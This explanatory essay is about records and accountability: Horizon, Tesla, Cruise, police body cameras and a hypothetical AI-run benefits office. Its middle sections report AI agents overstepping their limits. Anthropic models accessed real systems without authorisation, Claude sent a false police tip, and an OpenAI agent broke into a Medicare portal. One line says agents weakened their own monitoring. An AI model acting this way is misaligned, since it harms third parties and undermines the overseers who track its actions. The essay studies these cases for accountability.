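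Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases linked to Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, according to figures reported by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, after being convicted of stealing about £74,000 that Horizon had recorded as missing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more at once.

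The Act left out prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system. The department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters in connection with benefit fraud, and the Post Office had supported it. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that critics thought the department's reviews of those cases were far too slow.

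Comparing branches could have alerted people to the problem early. When hundreds of people with no criminal record appear to start stealing after their employer installs new software, the software is an obvious possible cause. But each court considered only one defendant and one set of accounts.

### The presumption that computers work

English law also made those accounts hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer's output as evidence to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault hadn't affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament repealed the section, and the courts went back to presuming that computers work. The Ministry of Justice's *Use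 of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the resulting rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

In a Horizon trial, the presumption worked like this:

1. The prosecution produced Horizon's figures, and the court presumed that Horizon had been working correctly.
2. The defendant could rebut this with evidence that the software might have been faulty.
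3. If she succeeded, the prosecution had to prove that it had been working.

Most defendants couldn't realistically get past the second step, because the evidence of faults was in error logs and lists of known bugs held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's data and didn't get what they needed. Jo Hamilton, another wrongly convicted subpostmaster, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the system was working, rather than the defendant having to prove a fault.

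The presumption makes more sense for simple machines such as breathalysers, which a technician can test against a sample of known strength. Nobody could check Horizon that way, because it connected thousands of branches and some of its faults appeared only in unusual circumstances. The courts have had trouble with their own software too. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes reports that the courts service for England and Wales covered up a bug that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it seem lost.

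Reform has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice sought views on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment and asked the government to offer an alternative.

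When the redrafted amendment was debated in March, the Conservative Lord Keen said the need to remove the presumption that computer evidence is reliable was "now clear", according to Parallel Parliament. By then ministers were planning to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. In the same debate, one supporter of the amendment thanked the minister but said her plan left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Lord Beamish said the Post Office was still fighting an appeal over Capture, the faulty program that some branches used before Horizon.

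The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) then included computer evidence under an item on encouraging lawyers to comply with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility", a much smaller change than restoring section 69. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action yet on a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. The committee had revised the rule and planned to study it further.

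English lawmakers will have to decide how any reform treats an AI system's log. The Ministry of Justice wants the reform to cover evidence that software generates, including by AI, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readings. The benefits office's log contains both. The man's letter is captured, and the model's conclusion that he hid his savings is generated. An entry stating that the income register returned €12,000 at 10:14 looks captured, but so did Horizon's entries for cash deliveries. If an English prosecutor used that entry to charge the man with fraud, and the court presumed it correct, the man would need evidence that the software might have been faulty. The vendor would probably hold that evidence.

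## Who holds the record, who reads it and what follows

The man facing a fraud charge would need evidence that the vendor controls. Premise 3 leaves out this obstacle by assuming that someone independent reads the record and that consequences follow. The earlier figures for the benefits office largely leave it out too, because they assume that the shares of harms found, attributed and acted on stay the same when software replaces the caseworkers.

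### Reading a sample

Say the office's AI system attaches a stranger's bank statement to 1 claim in 2,000, or about five claims a year. If an auditor reads *n* files picked at random, the chance of seeing at least one of these mix-ups is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ.

| Files read | Chance of finding at least one mix-up |
|---|---|
| 200 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 63% |
| 6,000 | 95% |

Reading 6,000 files at 20 minutes each would take one person more than a year and, on average, uncover only three of the five cases. Under the formula, each claim has an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of going wrong. If exactly five of the 10,000 files were wrong, reading about 4,500 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The same arithmetic applies to caseworkers' files, because a fuller record doesn't reduce the number of files somebody has to read.

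Sampling works better for common errors. If the office wrongly decides 5 percent of claims, an auditor who samples 200 should find about ten wrong decisions and can estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. But the auditor finds only about ten of the 500 people harmed, so *f*, the share of recorded harms that a reviewer finds, is about 0.02.

Complaints can help an audit more than a bigger sample can. If a claimant reports finding a stranger's bank statement in his file, an engineer can search the log for every claim where the name on the statement doesn't match the name on the form. This works only if the office stored the statements and a claimant has seen his file.

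### Screening the whole log

Software can also read all 10,000 claims without waiting for a complaint. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the mix-ups and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other claims:

- real flags: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100
- share of flags that are real: 4.5 ÷ 104.5 = about 4 in 100.

Staff now read about 105 files instead of 6,000 and can expect to find nearly all the cases. This large gain is the best reason to think that logs raise *f*. Software could screen caseworkers' notes too, but it can't do much with a note like "income over limit".

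The person who reads the flags is the weak point, because about 96 of every 100 flags are false and somebody who has dismissed 50 in a row may not look hard at the next. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about 31 percent of the flags real. The share of real flags depends just as much on how common the problem is. If the same software looked for the office's 500 wrong decisions with the same accuracy, it would raise 450 real flags and 95 false ones, so 83 percent would be real.

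The office would also have to test its software on claims whose correct answers are already known, to establish that it catches 90 percent of cases. Using the same model to decide claims and to screen them is risky, because a model that misreads a bank statement the first time may misread it again during the check. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker can share the blind spots of the system it checks. Only four of the 63 public sources they examined clearly described an independent checker.

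Anthropic has screened records on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organisations had not noticed the activity.

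Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-driven search of about 141,000 of the company's transcripts uncovered three incidents. The search missed a further set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

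Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

No team of people could have done this by reading transcripts at random. If each incident occupied one transcript, they would have needed to read about 250 million for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The first search still missed one of the four incidents, and Anthropic noticed only while preparing to show its records to someone else. The second search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check, but this can't show how well Claude recognises a kind of misconduct that nobody at Anthropic has yet identified.

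### Two incidents that took months to surface

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating it might have information about one of the cases.

The police first learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Both the company and the website had therefore held a record of the false tip throughout that time. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained about the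 delay.

Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after telling the police. In it, Anthropic groups this and similar cases into four categories and says they had "minimal real-world impact". It leaves out the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds, but the omissions leave outsiders with little evidence to check Anthropic's assessment against.

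The second incident was more serious. In June an OpenAI agent, working inside the company without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

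Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
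| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. It emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and the message went unread until a daily check the next afternoon. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

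The logs did help in both incidents. A person who sent a false tip or broke into a government website would be unlikely to tell the victim, and without its records OpenAI might never have discovered what its agent had done. But the delay could still prevent a remedy. If the benefits office gave claimants two months to appeal, they would miss the deadline if a mistake took 81 or 83 days to surface.

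OpenAI has also reported cases in which its agents weakened the monitoring that was supposed to watch them.

### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In both incidents the company that held the records chose to come forward. A company facing a lawsuit has more reason to keep quiet, and the victims may not know what to ask for.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and looked away from the road to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. She died, and he was seriously injured.

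The Tesla recorded the crash in what the company calls a collision snapshot, which included video from the car's sensors and data from its onboard systems. The car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within about three minutes, according to Electrek's chronology of the trial evidence. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the servers confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

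Tesla had a routine way to look up such a file. It explained that it can search for a snapshot by the ID of the car's Autopilot computer or by a number for the trip, according to a 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Yet for years the company told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have this file.

The police didn't get the data either. About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the car's Autopilot computer, which still held the snapshot, and the unit behind its central screen to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the meeting. A technician worked on the screen unit, copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence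 against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

By 2024 the victims' lawyers were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. That summer they got the two parts back from the Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer. The hacker objected because starting it can trigger software updates and put stored data at risk. After long negotiations, he worked from a forensic copy. In October, in a Starbucks, he took a few minutes to find the data marked for deletion and Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot.

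McGee had admitted that he was reaching for his phone, but the victims' lawyers waited five and a half years for the car's record of the same few seconds.

Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Testimony from its Autopilot team suggested that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Tesla denied hiding anything. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" and couldn't find the file. He told the jury that Tesla would never have wanted to conceal the file, because it helped Tesla's case. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to reimburse the victims' side for the cost of recovering it.

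Both sides used the recovered data at trial. It established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was to blame. A video made from the data showed the car detecting the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the spot where the couple stood. Tesla argued that this proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The victims' lawyers argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

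In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* explains that the jury set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla owed $243 million, which was the punitive damages plus its one-third share of the compensation, about $43 million. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

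Nobody can say how much the missing data affected that award. In its request for a new trial, Tesla argued that the evidence about the missing data was irrelevant and prejudicial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the verdict significantly. But in a webinar days after the trial, Phil Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson put more weight on other problems, including weak driver monitoring and Tesla's failure to keep Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

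Some of the evidence about monitoring came from Tesla's own records. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that McGee had 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" in three months, including one on the fatal drive. A driver who ignores repeated warnings to pay attention gets a strikeout, which temporarily locks them out of Autopilot. The car had recorded McGee's inattention many times before the fatal crash, but he could still turn Autopilot back on.

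Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. They want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if it counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

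The victims were also lucky that the police had kept the parts for five years and that the lawyers found a specialist who could read them. Smith (2026) adds in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that they could sue only because they weren't Tesla customers, whose contracts require private arbitration. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

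Victims elsewhere have had similar trouble. In October 2025 a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in another fatal-crash case for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing. When Tesla finally produced them, their format made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs", according to *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025).

An official investigation can make this kind of fight unnecessary, and its findings may favour the company. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But the board investigates only a small fraction of road crashes.

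### What Cruise showed the regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all of this. It quickly shared footage with regulators and some journalists to show that a human driver had hit her first. But the company neither showed nor mentioned the dragging, according to Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who wrote the answers for the Senate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and didn't receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, over poor internet connections,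 but hadn't pointed out the dragging.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It settled with the injured woman on undisclosed terms. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

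The fines came to little more than $2 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits mattered far more, and the department could suspend them without a trial. That power, more than the quality of the recordings, is probably why the case moved faster than Tesla's. Cruise needed the department's permission to operate, whereas the victims of the Key Largo crash could only ask a court to make Tesla look for a file.

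Smith argues that the best available guide to an automated driving system's safety is whether the company behind it is trustworthy. Proving safety directly takes millions of miles of driving, so regulators have to rely on the company's account. They can do so only if others can verify the company's data, including data about its failures. But he doesn't want public bodies to have unlimited access to companies' data. Companies hold information about people's movements that the police would otherwise need a warrant to get, and he wants public policy, not each company, to set the limits on handing it over.

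### A duty to explain without the evidence

Tesla and Cruise at least had the records that investigators wanted, but the benefits office might not. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov, argues that European law is getting better at identifying which organisation must answer for an automated decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain it. An AI-assisted decision results from a chain of models, data sources, software services and human choices, and different companies control different parts of that chain.

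For the refusal in March, the evidence might be divided like this:

| Evidence | Likely holder |
|---|---|
| The man's documents and the refusal letter | The office |
| The instructions sent to the model and the documents it looked up | The software vendor |
| The exact model version and any later changes | The company that developed the model |
| Server records of the request | The cloud provider |

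Piernot and Jankov say that businesses often log only what goes into an AI service and what comes out. They may not keep the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the settings or the steps that turned the model's output into a decision. A system that an office tested in spring may behave differently by autumn, and without a record of the changes, the office may be unable to tell which version produced a disputed result.

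A tribunal with authority over the office could order it to explain the refusal. The office would then have to ask its vendor, which might have to ask the model's developer. The developer may be in another country, and the contract may not promise such help. When a caseworker decides a claim, she and the file she wrote are usually in the same building. She might not remember the claim, or might lie about it, but the tribunal can question her directly.

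In the earlier calculation, with a complete log and the original shares, the office remedied 20 of 500 wrong decisions, compared with 8 under the caseworkers. If divided custody means that reviewers can attribute only 20 percent of the harms they find, instead of 80 percent, the office remedies only 5 (500 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5). Software that found 90 percent of the wrong decisions would raise the number remedied to 45, even at 20 percent attribution. But whoever runs that software needs access to the log, so bad custody arrangements could lower both the share of wrong decisions found and the share of harms attributed.

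The office can solve part of the problem when it buys the system. Its contract could require the vendor to deliver a full copy of the log every night, give notice of every model change and answer a tribunal's questions within a fixed time. A small office may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but a national ministry buying for hundreds of offices would probably have it.

The law could also make missing evidence count against whoever had the duty to keep it. American federal courts can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. That intent is hard for outsiders to prove, as the victims in the Tesla case discovered. A benefits tribunal could use a simpler rule that an office must decide a claim again if it can't show why it refused it. The man would then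 not have to prove the vendor's intent, and the office would have a strong reason to secure the records before buying the system.

### When a log takes the place of an answer

If no tribunal can ask such questions, a detailed log may even make the man's position worse. Suppose his savings, like the van owner's, came from an insurance payout. He writes to complain, and the office replies that the log shows the system applied the savings rule correctly. The reply looks thorough, and the complaint ends there unless somebody can make the office address his objection to the rule.

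Shi and DiFranzo argue that being able to observe an AI agent can become a substitute for accountability. Agents are attractive because nobody has to watch each step. Instead of a person checking the work along the way, somebody examines the records later, often when it is too late to stop the action. This saves the organisation time, but the user or another affected person has to prove the mistake from outside the organisation. At the benefits office, staff would no longer read each refusal before it went out, and the man would have to show that his was wrong while his rent went unpaid.

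Their survey of public sources gives some support to this worry. Forty of the 63 sources clearly described the tools through which an agent acts, but only six clearly described a point at which someone or something could stop it before a consequential step. Only one clearly described a way to challenge a decision, and it was a general design proposal for contestable AI rather than a description of a working agent. One researcher did the main classification, with no completed independent check, and many sources were rated "partial", a judgment another reader might have made differently.

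The Medicare breach shows the value of somebody who can demand answers. The public learned about the unread email and the nine days it took to reach the prime minister's office because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and a minister had to table almost 100 pages of them. The documents exposed delays inside the government as well as at OpenAI. The breach also led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law planned for 2027. But Payman addressed her request to the government, and outsiders know about OpenAI's side largely from the company's own disclosures and its messages to officials.

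Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving the affected person a reference number for the action, the reasons for it, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to have the action reviewed and corrected. The person shouldn't need access to the internal log to use any of these. The benefits office could print all four on its refusal letters, including those that caseworkers write.

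## What police body cameras changed

Recording caseworkers at the benefits office would repeat what police departments have already tried on a large scale. Since about 2014, most big American departments have put cameras on their officers while keeping them in the same job. The results show what a fuller record of people's work achieves by itself.

Body cameras spread after a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown in August 2014. The officer had no camera, and people disagreed about Brown's last moments. Brown's mother asked Missouri legislators to make body cameras standard equipment, according to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated their use in 2023. President Obama made the cameras central to his plans for restoring trust in the police. By 2016, nearly half of American police agencies and 80 percent of the largest had at least some cameras.

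In 2013, a year before Brown's death, federal judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that New York's stop-and-frisk practice, which Jung and colleagues later studied, was unconstitutional, and ordered the police to try cameras. She expected them to provide an objective record of each stop, encourage more lawful and respectful behaviour on both sides, and keep complaints from coming down to one person's word against another's. Many officers came to like the cameras because they thought footage would protect them from false complaints.

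### What the reviews found

The newest review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025, for the American Institutes for Research), offers weak evidence of better police behaviour. It pooled 18 American studies of ways to reduce police use of force and complaints against officers. Officers under a reform used force 11 percent less than comparison officers and drew 18 percent fewer complaints, but neither difference was statistically significant.

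Only ten of the 18 studies tested cameras. The rest covered training, hiring rules, limits on Tasers and federal oversight. The closest estimate for cameras comes from 13 studies of policies, including those ten. Force and complaints together fell by about 16 percent, but the drop was again not statistically significant.

The clearest result came from two trials of volunteer officers, in which force and complaints fell by 31 percent. In the ten studies where participation was compulsory, the fall was about 8 percent and could easily have been due to chance. The two volunteer trials randomly assigned cameras among the volunteers, so the larger fall doesn't simply show that volunteers are gentler officers. But volunteers may be more willing to switch a camera on. Jefferys and colleagues also suggest that officers in these early trials expected closer scrutiny than their supervisors could provide.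 The gap between the voluntary and compulsory studies could also be due to chance.

The largest review of cameras alone is an older one, *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020). It combined 30 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy, and found a clear fall only in complaints. *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* (Williams, Weil and colleagues, 2021) added two large new studies to the same data. The brackets in the table give 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data.

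| Review | Change in use of force | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferys and colleagues (all reforms) | −11% (−25 to +5) | −18% (−39 to +12) |
| Williams and colleagues (cameras) | −9.6% (−21.3 to +3.8) | −16.9% (−28.2 to −3.8) |
| Lum and colleagues (cameras) | −6.8% (−19.5 to +7.9) | −16.6% (−30.0 to −0.7) |

The larger fall in force that Williams and colleagues report depends on one of the two studies they added. The other was a trial in New York City, where force rose by 1.9 percent, which would have pulled the average towards zero. Using data from 2,380 police departments, the economist Taeho Kim compared those that adopted cameras slightly earlier with those that adopted them slightly later. Killings by police fell by 41 percent after adoption, with a confidence interval from 2 to 76 percent. In New Jersey, where Kim had more detailed data, force that caused injury fell by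 42 percent.

It is debatable whether Kim's results belong in an average with randomised trials, because departments chose when to buy cameras and may have been changing other things too. Kim reduced this problem by using the delay between a department's decision to adopt cameras and the day officers started wearing them, since another reform would be unlikely to begin after exactly the same delay. Still, a fall of 41 percent is hard to reconcile with the national total. Police killed more than 1,200 people in 2024, when most large departments had cameras, compared with roughly 1,100 a year in the mid-2010s. Killings might have risen further without cameras, but the true effect is probably nearer the bottom of Kim's range.

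Williams and colleagues argue that a city deciding whether to buy cameras should compare expected benefits with costs rather than wait for statistical significance. They estimate benefits of about $5 for every dollar spent, with a defensible range from 95 cents to more than $26. That is a sensible way to decide, but most of the benefit comes from reduced force, the effect they are least sure of. They also say there is a 1 in 7 chance that cameras have no effect on force. That figure is actually the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if cameras had no effect, so a mayor can't use it to judge how likely cameras are to work.

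### From Rialto to Washington

Much of the early enthusiasm for body cameras came from a 2012 trial in Rialto, a small Californian city. Researchers randomly assigned 988 shifts to be worked with or without cameras, and officers used force 52 percent less on the shifts with cameras. But only 54 officers took part, and Williams and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant. The same officers also worked both kinds of shift, so habits from one could have carried over to the other.

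Washington, DC, ran a far bigger trial a few years later, which Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock describe in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. The city randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers and followed both groups for at least seven months. The researchers published their analysis plan before they had the results, and two teams analyzed the data separately. They counted officers' reported uses of force, civilian complaints to the police or an independent office, and many kinds of arrests, tickets and court outcomes. The main results cover the 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts.

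| Effect of a camera, per 1,000 officers per year | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | +74 | 87 |
| Complaints | +57 | 41 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | 277 |

An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, and none of these comes close. Yokum and colleagues slightly overstate the trial's precision when they say their sample was large enough to detect small effects. The estimated rise in force is about 9 percent, with a confidence interval from −12 to +30 percent, so the trial can't rule out a 12 percent fall, which a city would welcome. It does rule out anything like the halving in Rialto, at least in Washington.

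Officers forgetting or refusing to record can't explain the result, because those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. A better explanation is that cameras also affected the officers without them, since officers with and without cameras answered about a third of calls together. In a Boston trial, for example, officers without cameras who worked in the same districts as camera wearers had 38 percent fewer complaints than officers in districts with no cameras. But if cameras had improved both groups' behavior in Washington, force and complaints should have dropped after the cameras arrived, and they didn't drop for either group.

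Some people object that cameras may have had little left to improve in Washington, because its police were already well supervised and the Justice Department had overseen reforms to their use of force from 2001. Yokum and colleagues accept that the city may be unusual, but point out that they in effect ran seven small trials, one in each district. Levels of force and complaints differed a lot between districts, yet the effect of cameras was small in all of them. This only partly answers the objection, because all seven districts had the same chief, rules and disciplinary system. The result is most relevant to departments with similar management, and less relevant to those where nobody had been checking on officers.

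To test whether bystanders' phones and street cameras were already restraining officers, the researchers also looked at force used at night, when fewer other cameras would be recording. They again found no effect from body cameras.

### What a fall in complaints means

The number of complaints depends on how often officers mistreat people and on how often those people complain. Suppose officers mistreat 1,000 people a year and 10 percent of them complain, which makes 100 complaints. After the department buys cameras, the total falls to about 83, close to the average in the reviews. Any of these could be the reason:

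| Cases of mistreatment | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 10% | 83 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 83 |
| 700 | 12% | 84 |

People might complain less because they fear the footage makes them look bad or think what happened won't seem serious enough on video. Others might complain more because they finally have evidence. Some of the missing complaints may have been false, as officers hoped. Lum and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which of these effects is largest.

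The New York trial shows why the effects of cameras are hard to measure. It covered 3,889 officers in 40 precincts, and the researchers assigned cameras to whole precincts to limit spillover. Complaints fell by 21 percent in the precincts with cameras, but recorded stops rose by 39 percent, and reviewers were more likely to judge those stops illegal. Officers with cameras may have stopped more people unlawfully. Or they may have stopped the same number as before but filled in the form more often because a video now existed, in which case the cameras exposed misconduct that had previously gone unrecorded.

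Figures for force have a similar problem, because most come from officers' own reports. An officer who knows that a shove is on video has more reason to report it, so more honest reporting could hide a real fall in force. In the same way, driverless taxis appeared to crash more often than human drivers until researchers adjusted for the difference in recording. Yokum and colleagues think it implausible that cameras greatly reduced unreported force while barely changing reported force, but they couldn't test this with their data.

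### Who switches the camera on

Unlike an AI system's log, most body cameras rely on the officer being recorded to turn them on. In nine of the 30 studies that Lum and colleagues reviewed, officers had wide discretion over when to record, and in 14 they had little or none. Cameras may reduce force more when departments restrict this choice, but the comparison relies on few studies. Washington's officers recorded nearly everything and did not use less force.

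When police in Memphis beat Tyre Nichols to death in January 2023, some officers took their cameras off. Others hit him while their cameras were recording, which suggests they didn't expect anyone to act on the footage. According to ProPublica, their unit had regularly abused residents on camera before without consequences.

People are now having the same argument about federal immigration officers. In July 2026, officers from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed a man driving to work in Houston and, days later, a 25-year-old motorist in Maine. No body camera recorded either shooting, according to ABC News' *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026). ICE then hurried to finish a camera rollout that had been delayed for years.

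In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended cameras that start automatically in some situations, such as when an officer draws a weapon. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, refused because such cameras might record informants or victims without permission. ABC News' *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate* (2026) adds that some officers didn't know whether to record vehicle searches. Staff at one office had been trained but were so unsure of the rules that they hadn't started using their cameras. The privacy concern is valid mainly for planned meetings. An officer who draws a gun unexpectedly is unlikely to be interviewing an informant, and has little time to think about turning on a camera.

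### Who sees the footage

ProPublica looked at every killing by American police in June 2022 and found 79 with body camera footage. A year and a half later, police had released footage of 33 of them, or 42 percent. In 2015, South Carolina became the first state to require the cameras, but under the same law, the footage is not a public record.

In 2020, New York's police department promised to publish footage of serious incidents within 30 days. By December 2023, it had met that deadline for two of 380 such incidents. The department told reporters that privacy and other laws sometimes prevented release.

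The department also controlled what its overseers could see. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints against officers, but it had to ask the police for each recording. In nearly one in five cases, the department said footage didn't exist, but the board later found that it did. Board investigators had to agree not to pursue any unrelated misconduct they noticed while watching.

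In April 2019 an officer shot and killed Kawaski Trawick in his Bronx apartment less than two minutes after arriving. The city's civilian review board had 18 months under state law, until about October 2020, to bring disciplinary charges. It didn't get the full body camera video until January 2021, after a judge had ordered the police to give it to a legal charity. A police department judge later wrote that she had "serious doubts" about the officer's decisions, but recommended no discipline because the board had missed the deadline. In December 2023 the department agreed to give the board footage within 90 days of a request.

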